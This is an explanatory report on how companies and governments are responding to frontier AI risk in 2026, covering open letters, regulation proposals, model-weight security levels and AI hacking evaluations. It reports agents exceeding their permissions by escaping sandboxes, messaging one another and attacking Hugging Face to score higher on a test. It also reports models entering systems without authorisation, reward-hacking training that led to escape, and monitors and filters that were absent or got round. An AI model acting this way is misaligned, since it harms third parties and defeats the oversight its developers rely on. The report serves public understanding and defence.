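# Corporate security spending and government regulation as responses to frontier AI risk

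## What are companies and governments being asked to do about frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that people build on them. The few companies that train such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, are usually called frontier developers. During 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems broke into computers without permission, developers, security firms, researchers and legislators made a series of public appeals. Some were for companies of every kind to spend more on security, and others were for governments to impose legally binding rules on frontier developers.

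Much of the worry is about agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to pursue a task over many steps with little human direction. An agent can find a fault in a program, write and install the repair, and move on to the next fault, whereas a chatbot would suggest a repair and leave a person to apply it. The same freedom lets an agent do damage that nobody asked for.

Catastrophic risk is the chance that one event or a linked series of events will cause many deaths or very large economic damage. Most of the appeals described below are about this risk, not about harms that are serious but much smaller in scale, such as those from a chatbot's bad medical advice.

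A voluntary measure against catastrophic risk is a safety step that a company takes or promises without being legally required to. For example, OpenAI has a "mandatory" check that a new model behaves as intended before staff may use it widely, but only OpenAI's own management requires it. Regulation consists of state rules that bind companies and carry penalties.

Security spending is of two kinds. Developer security is what a frontier developer spends to stop people from stealing or misusing its models, and to keep its own agents within the systems they are allowed to use. OpenAI pays for this when it seals off the computers on which its agents train. Defensive security is what every other organisation spends to protect itself from attacks carried out with or by AI, such as when a hospital replaces software that the supplier no longer repairs. A few rich companies pay for developer security,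 while every bank, school and town council with a network has to pay for defensive security.

### Three routes to catastrophe

People who make these appeals are worried about three kinds of disaster. One is misuse, in which an attacker uses a model as a tool. Criminals who could never have hired expert hackers might use an AI system to find the weak points in a water treatment plant and shut it down. Hospitals and water plants are the standard examples because AI makes advanced hacking cheaper and such places often have old systems and small budgets, as in Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Misuse also includes biological weapons.

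Another risk is theft. A trained model consists of numbers called model weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of an unreleased model from a developer's servers, it could run the model on its own machines, where the developer could not monitor its use or refuse requests.

The remaining route is loss of control, in which agents pursue an aim against the wishes of the people who run them. A mild case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a locked test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to score higher on a cybersecurity test (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

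Defensive security helps against cyberattacks by a criminal with a chatbot, a thief with a stolen model or a runaway agent, since a well-secured server is harder for any of them to enter. It does very little against a biological weapon. Developer security works earlier, on the model itself, and addresses all three routes, but it protects only the models of developers who pay for it. An attacker can turn to a less careful company or to an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published so that anyone can run and alter it.

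### The open letters of July and August

More than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and other developers, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described it as a request for Washington's help with the tools for a slowdown, in case one becomes necessary. The signatories fear that AI will automate much of AI research, and that models will then improve faster than anyone can understand or control them. The statement, as quoted by the AI writer Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for setting the pace of AI development.

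This is a modest request. As The Decoder put it, the signatories want the ability to brake, and they disagree with one another about much else. They did not propose a pause or say what the tools would be. OpenAI endorsed the statement as a company, though its wording put the need for pacing "at some point in the future", as Mowshowitz recorded.

More usefully, the statement explains why companies turned to a government. Each company and each country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by pressing on whatever the others do, although all might prefer that everyone slowed down. If Anthropic waits six months and its rivals do not, Anthropic loses customers and the dangerous model arrives anyway.

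A month later came an appeal about spending. On 27 August OpenAI published OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter with more than 100 organisations behind it at first and more than 150 by the count of TechInformed. Its premise is that AI-enabled attacks will become far more common and more skilled within months, and that defenders who use AI now can repair years of accumulated weaknesses before that happens. The signatories addressed four groups:

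- Every organisation should make cyber defence an immediate concern of its leadership, fix its most dangerous weaknesses, check that the fixes work, and give each user and program only the access it needs. Code that AI has written needs the same scrutiny as any other.
- Security firms and their technology partners should test defences continuously against frontier AI, help operators of essential services to install the tools, and share what they learn about attackers. They should judge progress by how many organisations they protect, how fast they contain attacks and whether repairs hold.
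- Governments should coordinate the response, pay for the defence of services that lack staff or money, widen the schemes that give trusted defenders access to the most capable models, and impose costs on attackers.
- Frontier developers should provide model access, "significant funding", training and practical help, and should make it possible to trace what an agent does and who answers for it.

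Almost all of these requests concern defensive security. The signatories mainly asked frontier developers to help other organisations. They did not specifically ask developers to guard their weights or contain the agents they test, which is striking because OpenAI organised the letter five weeks after disclosing what its agents had done. They also named no sum, deadline or new legal duty for private companies. TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals group calling for greater cybersecurity protection against AI* treated the letter as the next best option after the industry failed to get a slowdown, on the reasoning that if nobody can hold the technology back, the potential targets should be prepared.

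### The September appeals and the replies

In a letter dated 4 September and published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI safety urged developers to work together. They judged that coordinated pacing was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe. Also in early September, within five days of the letter, a company appealed to legislators.

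On 9 September, OpenAI called on Congress to pass mandatory national AI rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, writes that AI which speeds up AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments". He wants the rules to apply only to the handful of companies at the frontier, with duties that increase with a model's capabilities. OpenAI's fuller blueprint covers testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reporting. Until Congress acts, Lehane supports state laws, including some California bills that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse. A Reuters report published in The Star, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026), linked the change to misbehaviour by OpenAI's own agents.

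Three days later Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that drew far more attention. Amodei (2026) argues that investment in safety is no longer enough and that developers must slow the rate at which models improve. He writes that progress has become drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mostly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He also cites the Hugging Face incident, which did little damage. He thinks a more capable swarm of agents with the same disregard for its instructions could do catastrophic damage, and he worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. He presents this forecast only as a worry, though the incident itself is well documented.

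His plan has three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law would otherwise get in the way.
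3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

By pacing, Amodei means that companies keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and that outsiders confirm this. He accepts that extra time helps only if researchers can use it, and that they had little use for it in 2023, when models were too weak to teach them much about dangerous behaviour. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he believes an extra year or two of that work would greatly reduce the risk.

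Rivals quickly agreed, at least in part. Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would also admit outside evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", but later added that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk's idea is much weaker because, although withholding a model keeps criminals from buying access, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and thieves can copy an unreleased model.

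President Trump dismissed the warnings as exaggerated, said that whoever wins AI wins, and posted on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Two of his allies gave fuller arguments in WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that a rush to regulate would lose the race to China and that technology companies should take the lead on safety. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told developers to slow down if they thought it right and to stop pretending they needed permission. Sacks is right that any single company can stop when it likes, but he does not address the prisoner's dilemma, which is the reason the companies gave for wanting help.

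On 30 November, Amodei outlined five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). They include risk assessments before training, government power to block a dangerous model, and a legal waiting period before a developer uses a new model to build its successor. He still considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further, with a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

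### What the signatories sell

Many of those giving this advice would profit if others followed it. Business Standard's list of signatories to the August letter includes CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Check Point and Zscaler, which sell security products, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, which sell the AI that the letter recommends defenders use. That month, OpenAI also announced partnerships to put its cyber models into existing security services.

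None of this makes the advice wrong. Security firms see more attacks than almost anyone, and an engineer can check for unpatched software without trusting the vendor who warned about it. Major banks, which mostly buy security rather than sell it, also signed. But the letter contains no estimate of how far extra spending would reduce the risk, so the claim that everyone should spend more rests largely on the word of sellers and needs evidence from other sources.

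Appeals for regulation raise a similar doubt. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, a well-resourced developer already does everything on OpenAI's list. Such rules would cost OpenAI little and a poorer challenger more, though Lehane answers that they would exempt small companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed that everyone slow down. The conservative opinion site Hot Air goes further in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), charging that outside evaluators would come from a circle with financial and personal ties to Anthropic. The piece is hostile and treats motive as proof, but it is fair to ask who chooses and pays the evaluators in any such scheme. Sacks suspects another motive,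 fear of lawsuits after a damaging attack.

Some evidence points the other way. Altman postponed OpenAI's share sale until at least 2027, citing safety, and Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Investors did not seem to mind Anthropic's plans. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading after the November essay, according to Reuters, as cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. One morning's trading is weak evidence of motive, and knowing the motive for a measure would not show whether it works.

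### Spending by choice and spending by law

Security spending and regulation are not strict alternatives, because a company can pay for a safeguard by choice or because a law requires it. Anthropic uses outside evaluators voluntarily, and The Indian Express' *Let AI safety catch up* proposes that governments make them compulsory. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Lehane wants industry standards to complement federal law, not replace it.

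Corporate security spending and government regulation compete when people offer one as a reason to do without the other. Examples are Johnson's preference for company leadership over quick legislation and the view that hardened targets make a slowdown unnecessary. The two can also compete for staff and money, since time an engineer spends documenting compliance is time not spent on repairs. But each might fill gaps the other leaves. Regulation might restrain a developer in a race, which a hospital's new firewall can't do, but the hospital would still need to repair its own network even if a rule governed how OpenAI tests its models.

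## What would AI developers buy with more security money?

Developer security starts with the model weights, because someone who steals them gets the model without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the nonprofit research organisation RAND (2024), cites a reported training cost of nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, whereas a thief with suitable computers could run a stolen model for less than half a cent per 750 words. A thief can also remove the safety training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, according to *Security*, a talk by Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry task force on security.

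Developers also have research secrets, the methods that make one company's models better than another's. These are harder to protect than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal one. The paper's main remedy is to divide the knowledge so that few employees know a whole method. This makes any one leak less damaging, but at its strictest it hinders ordinary research.

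Finally, a developer has to contain its own AI agents. It trains and tests them in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers where an agent can run programs without affecting anything outside. A security flaw in a sandbox endangers other companies as well as the developer.

### What each purchase prevents

Every person or program with access to the weights gives an attacker one more account to take over, so developers try to keep the number small. Some of RAND's experts thought weights could never be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Developers can partly avoid this dispute by giving researchers a software interface that lets them run and study a model but not easily copy it.

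Hardware can protect the weights even after an attacker has got past the software. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so a physical limit on how fast data can leave the storage system makes them slow to steal. Copying a two-terabyte model at one megabyte a second would take about 23 days, which gives a security team time to notice. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits would barely affect normal work, while others expected severe disruption. The experts agreed much more about confidential computing, in which chips keep the weights encrypted except while the processor is using them. RAND considered the technology immature in 2024, and chips on sale in early 2026 still fell short of what the highest security level requires.

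Developers vet staff and require two people to approve sensitive operations, in case a foreign agency bribes or threatens an employee. They can't simply copy the government's methods. Thiergart thinks that official security clearances take too long for the AI industry, and that many of its technical staff are foreign nationals whom companies could not replace.

The other main purchases mostly concern agents. A sealed sandbox keeps an agent off the internet, and monitoring catches one that tries to get out. OpenAI's monitors include AI systems that read an agent's actions and its chain of thought, the working notes a model produces before it acts. Developers also pay for incident response, which means having people on call day and night to answer alarms, with the authority to stop a run.

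### RAND's five security levels

RAND sorted protective measures into five levels, according to the attacker each level should stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND's researchers interviewed more than 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They listed 38 ways of stealing model weights and asked the experts which attackers could manage each one.

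| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, regular software updates, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort | Storage of weights on servers only, logs of sensitive access, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees | Copy-resistant interfaces, a programme against insider threats, two independent layers of security |
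| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on data leaving the system, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

The lists are long because a thief needs only one way in. If a developer guards its main servers well but keeps a spare copy of the weights on a less secure machine, the thief can steal that copy. Some ways in are also cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

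In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet possible. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft from Thiergart's task force, has since set out much of what it would take. The draft assumes an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. To defend against this, developers would keep the weights on a network with no outside connections, in a building shielded against stray electronic signals, where even people with the highest clearance would work in pairs.

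Much of this takes years to put in place. A developer has to plan such a building before construction starts and persuade chip makers to put security features into designs that take years to develop. It may also need government help to vet its staff. The task force wants developers to start now, so that by 2028 or 2029 they could reach SL5 within six months of deciding to.

RAND's experts largely agreed on how much safer the first two security levels would make a developer, but they disagreed about the higher levels. Some believed that SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation. RAND presents the levels as a rough guide, and a developer can't use them to calculate what an extra $100 million would achieve.

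### How far developers have got

Thiergart said in May 2025 that no developer's security level (SL) was public. She estimated that most were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, a few very advanced ones might have started on SL4, and some were much further behind. She works with the companies' security teams, so her guess is better informed than most, but it is informal and a year and a half old.

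Published plans were not much more ambitious. AI Lab Watch, a newsletter critical of the developers, compared some of these plans with RAND's security levels. It found that Google DeepMind recommended roughly SL4 only once AI does its own research with almost no human involvement, and that OpenAI's plans resembled SL2 or slightly better. Both companies may have gone further since.

Anthropic publishes security goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. For its current models, it aims for strong protection against most thieves, but says it cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future ones. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. The prototype mainly tested how much the precautions would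 slow people down, and Anthropic had not focused on physical security to match. A wider programme to fix many smaller weaknesses has a target date of July 2027.

Outsiders mostly have to take such statements on trust. Brundage (2026) writes that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety and security claims are accurate. The best public evidence of how well the defences work is their failures in the summer of 2026.

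### What failed in the summer of 2026

In April, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) listed tighter access controls, stronger separation of sensitive systems and better monitoring as improvements already under way. Three months later, OpenAI's agents got out and broke into Hugging Face while the company was testing their hacking skills with fewer safeguards than its public products have.

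The agents were supposed to work alone and offline, but many found ways to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained full control of a group of OpenAI's research computers before OpenAI stopped them.

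According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), several safeguards were missing from these tests. The company already had monitors that read agents' chains of thought, but it was not running them. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. The tests also lacked the instructions and controls that surround the public version of ChatGPT. In a later experiment, adding these cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. The sandboxes' security also depended on a shared internal service they connected to, which had flaws that OpenAI did not know about.

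This is a good case for monitoring, but OpenAI ran the experiments itself, after the event. During the investigation it also used hindsight to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour, so they may do worse against an escape that looks different.

It's less clear that money would have fixed the response. An OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related failure in early July did not grasp its significance. Staff repaired the faults they had found and restarted the tests, and within days the agents were attacking other companies. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned it was responsible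 only when it asked for the cancellation of credentials that had already stopped working.

The research groups METR and Redwood Research reviewed the incident independently, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The missed warnings date from May and June, so the public account of them comes mainly from OpenAI.

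After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic checked its own tests and found a simpler fault. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems without permission. An outside organisation's test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet, although the models' instructions said it was not, so the models did not have to break through any barrier. Anthropic concluded that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the correct set-up of the environment, and that it needed several.

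In April, Anthropic had already put security ahead of other work across the company, including research where necessary. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and paused most new product features. It also reduced the number of accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Most teams had met their targets by early summer. By Anthropic's own account, this work missed evaluations, especially those in other organisations' environments. Checking the internet connection before each test would presumably have cost far less than 150 engineers' time, and might have prevented all three incidents.

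Isolation would not have helped in another case. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. The testers had deliberately given it internet access. Some tests and much ordinary work require that access, and in those cases a developer has to rely on monitoring the agent and on having trained it to behave.

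### The response and its cost

OpenAI paused some training and moved staff to security, safety and alignment (making models behave as intended). It now requires stronger isolation for programs that models write and more barriers between risky work and the internet, so that a single breach should not let an agent escape. It also monitors all training and tests in which its more capable models use tools. When the most serious kind of alarm goes off, staff are expected to pause the work unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

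Anthropic built a detector that blocks an agent's attempts to probe or escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also asked outside testers to check before every test that the sandbox is sealed, to let the model try to escape under close supervision first, and to state in each prompt what the model may and may not touch.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a rare figure for the cost of security measures. The company estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors, though the share varies a great deal between tasks. At that rate, OpenAI needs about one chip for monitoring for every five that run agents. This is a substantial but not prohibitive expense for a company whose chips are always in demand.

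Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives a dollar figure for its programme in these accounts. OpenAI refers to "great cost" and to delays in its research, and Anthropic reports the number of engineers and weeks involved. Without a budget to compare with results, it is hard to tell whether either company spends too little or spends on the wrong things. The accounts do suggest that much of what security takes from a developer is time. For a developer in a race, the hardest thing to give up may be a month of its best engineers' work on new projects.

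### Which routes to catastrophe stay open

This spending does most to prevent theft. Measures up to SL3 should keep out criminals, who might otherwise publish or sell what they stole. But protection against the most determined states may come too late. The SL5 draft is mainly for companies close to automating their own research. Anthropic thinks its models could do the work of large, top research teams, including in AI, as soon as early 2027. If that forecast and the task force's timetable are both right, the most valuable models will exist for a year or more before anyone can protect them properly.

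Containment and monitoring are worth having against loss of control, and the July incidents show how much a developer risks without them. But they don't remove an agent's reason for trying to escape. During the attack, 93% of the tasks that OpenAI's agents discussed with one another came from a set of 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved, and the agents rarely gave up. OpenAI is now training models to stop safely when a task is impossible. This is alignment work, which a security budget would not normally include.

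An experiment at Anthropic also suggests that training is part of the cause. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real training tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model then tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other companies' systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. Anthropic does not claim that cheating in training is the only cause.

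Containment may also get harder as models improve. Thiergart wants developers to spend much more on it, but believes that no system could indefinitely contain an AI far more capable than humans, and that strong containment would only give people time to find better solutions. The first draft of the SL5 standard does not include measures specifically for misaligned AI, although many defences against spies would also hinder a misaligned agent.

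Protecting the weights leaves misuse by paying customers largely unaddressed, because a criminal with an account doesn't need to steal the weights. RAND's security levels don't cover such misuse. Developers try to prevent it with other tools, such as identity checks and filters that block dangerous requests, but these can fail too. When Anthropic tested its filters against biological weapons requests, an automated attacker did at least as well as the best human entrant in all 24 comparisons. It needed one or two days, while the human contest had taken weeks to months. Anthropic can use such results to repair its filters, but an outsider with a similar system could look for the same gaps.

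Security spending also does not restrain a developer's own decision to release a model. In its April plan, OpenAI argued against limiting models with advanced hacking skills to a very small number of partners, because it wanted many more defenders to have them. That may be the right choice, but better protection of the weights does not affect it. An open-weight model's weights are already public, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* reports that OpenAI considers the hacking abilities of some open-weight models to be only a few months behind the frontier. If that gap holds, even perfect protection of the leading models' weights would keep a given hacking ability from criminals for only a few months.

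## Should other organisations spend more to defend against AI-enabled attacks?

The case for spending more on defensive security, and for doing so soon, rests on four claims:

1. AI makes it cheaper to find flaws in software and to use them for a break-in.
2. Defenders can use the best models before attackers can, because developers choose who gets access.
3. That head start ends once models of similar skill are widely available.
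4. So a repair made now is worth more than the same repair made later.

### The falling cost of an attack

Much of the public evidence on cost comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that the model has to take over. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a small company with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

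AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model averaged 16. A later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and also solved "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had solved, in 3 of 10. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, though AISI later put the figure at 3. With so few attempts, small differences between models mean little.

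AISI also measures how long a hacking task a model can manage alone. It estimates how long each task in a large set would take a human expert, then works out the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In November 2025 it thought this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. The first rate means that the length nearly triples in a year, and the second that it grows almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

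These doubling times are rough estimates. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI timed real experts on little more than a third of the set. Mythos Preview completed all six long tasks every time, so AISI can't use them to find the model's limit. AISI also restricts how much text a model may process on each task, which makes results comparable over the years but understates what the models can do.

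AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, "Zero Energy", which simulates a company doing secret commercial research. Its internal traffic is encrypted or signed, its machines have automated protection, and administrators use a separate workstation. Unlike the earlier ranges, it has no deliberately planted way in. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

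AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models solved Zero Energy the first time AISI used it. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A typical successful run with GPT-6 Astra cost $429. With GPT-6.2 Astra, a typical successful run cost $168 and took about 15 hours, and the fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50.

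Less advanced attacks are getting cheaper too. A full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model from November 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, got equally far for an estimated $46.

### What a simulated network leaves out

None of this shows that a model could break into a well-run bank. The Last Ones has no defenders or defensive software, and a model isn't penalised for setting off an alarm. Zero Energy has automated protection, but no person or AI responds to what it detects. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists many caveats. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, so they didn't refuse to attack as the public versions might. It had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords,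 because the feature worked badly in the simulation. The models only had to recover the scrambled password of a single administrator account.

Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a mistake in the set-up also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking in from outside, although they still had no login details. The test is therefore better evidence of what an attacker could do from inside a network than of how it would get in.

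Some of the differences make real networks easier to attack because, unlike Zero Energy, they can have careless users and forgotten old machines. AISI treats the results as a minimum, since it thinks a bigger budget or a human guiding the model would improve them. Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's public authority on cybersecurity, warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or get past a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided.

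Tests on real software gave similar results. Irregular, a security laboratory that worked with OpenAI, set the models 226 challenges. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Astra's successes included attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the hardest group, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an account by the security vendor Socket.

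Outside the laboratory, the Canadian government, the European Commission and the UK's Department for Work and Pensions have all recently suffered AI-assisted attacks, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The UK attack disabled some of the department's online services for days. But "AI-assisted" is a broad term, and we can't tell from it whether the attackers could have succeeded without AI.

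### Finding flaws and fixing them

A developer that keeps its model weights private can let defenders use a model first. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations early access for defensive work. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that such previews were meant to let trusted companies and government bodies strengthen their systems before attackers had similar tools. OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has about 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces.

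Approval did not always give defenders useful access. Frontier models refused requests from many of them, because a request to find a flaw can look much the same whether it comes from a security team or a criminal. Partly for this reason, OpenAI gave vetted defenders a less restricted model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

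Defenders who do get access to frontier models can use them to find flaws. When AISI tried several on one of its own systems, every model found something worth repairing. *When AI leaves the lab*, an account of UK government trials, reports that the choice of model mattered less than how the teams used it. The best results came from giving models small, tightly defined tasks within an organised process, with a human expert checking anything important. An organisation may therefore get much of the benefit without the newest or most expensive model.

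Repairing a software flaw is harder than finding one. An attacker can stop after finding one usable flaw, whereas a defender has to confirm the flaw, write a repair, test it and install it on machines that people are using. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra found several unknown flaws in operating systems and, within 12 hours, built a working attack on the hardened core of one of them. OpenAI disclosed the flaws but is withholding the products' names because they may still be unrepaired.

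The number of flaws found is a poor measure of a defensive programme, because a list of 1,000 flaws protects nobody until someone installs the fixes, and it could help an attacker who steals it. CSIS accepts that the strongest results for AI-assisted defence still come from pilots and controlled settings, and it expects a period of severe vulnerability before organisations fully deploy the new defences. It also cites experts who warn that AI-written code introduces new vulnerabilities in more than 10% of cases.

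Defenders could speed up repairs by letting AI agents act without asking a person, but most don't want to. In a global survey by the accounting and consulting firm PwC, only 22% of respondents would allow fully autonomous defensive action. This caution is reasonable given what agents did in the summer of 2026, but it causes delays that attackers don't face.

### How long the head start lasts

OpenAI calls the present period a "defender's window". It may be short, since AISI found that leading open-weight models were only 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in hacking, and the NCSC expects open models to match Astra's skills during 2027.

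Each new frontier model can find flaws the last one missed, which gives defenders new work and, some months later, gives attackers new opportunities. If a company had asked GPT-5.6 Sol to break into a network like Zero Energy, Sol would probably have failed every time and the company might have felt safe, but Astra would then have got in. Searching for flaws with AI is therefore a recurring expense.

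Spending early makes most sense for measures that work whatever flaw the attacker finds. Taking a machine off the internet, deleting an unused account or keeping a tested backup will still help when the next model arrives. An AI scan loses value much sooner, and a better one may cost less in six months. This is a reason to put the durable measures first, though not a good reason to leave known flaws open while waiting.

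### What OpenAI's $1 billion buys

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI committed $1 billion to help organisations with small security budgets, and it wants them to use the money within six months. It is giving priority to water and electricity operators, local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and the volunteers who maintain open-source software. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), the commitment covers subsidised access to its cyber models, training, technical support and partnerships. The first partner is the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which supports thousands of American public bodies. OpenAI will start by training a group of the center's public-sector and water-system members.

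OpenAI's announcement does not give a count of flaws found or fixed. The closest it comes is an example from earlier in the year, when OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits, access and technical help to states and utilities affected by attacks on American water systems. Teams used the help to check their code, develop repairs and confirm that the repairs worked, without interrupting the water supply. That is the right kind of result, but OpenAI does not report how many utilities took part.

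Much of the $1 billion is also in kind. A water company can use it to run OpenAI's models, but presumably not to hire an engineer or replace a 20-year-old controller. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* similarly notes that many of these organisations need more workers who understand the physical systems they protect. The six months end in early March 2027, perhaps before open models reach Astra's level, and the announcement doesn't say what access will cost after that.

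### What companies are spending

Two surveys from the autumn of 2026 seem to contradict each other. IANS, a research and advisory firm, surveyed 500 security chiefs in the United States and found that median growth in their budgets was flat. Infosecurity Magazine reported that 55% of them had kept their budgets level or cut them. In PwC's *2027 Global Digital Trust Insights* (2026), a survey of 3,934 executives in 71 countries, 84% of security and finance leaders expected their budgets to rise.

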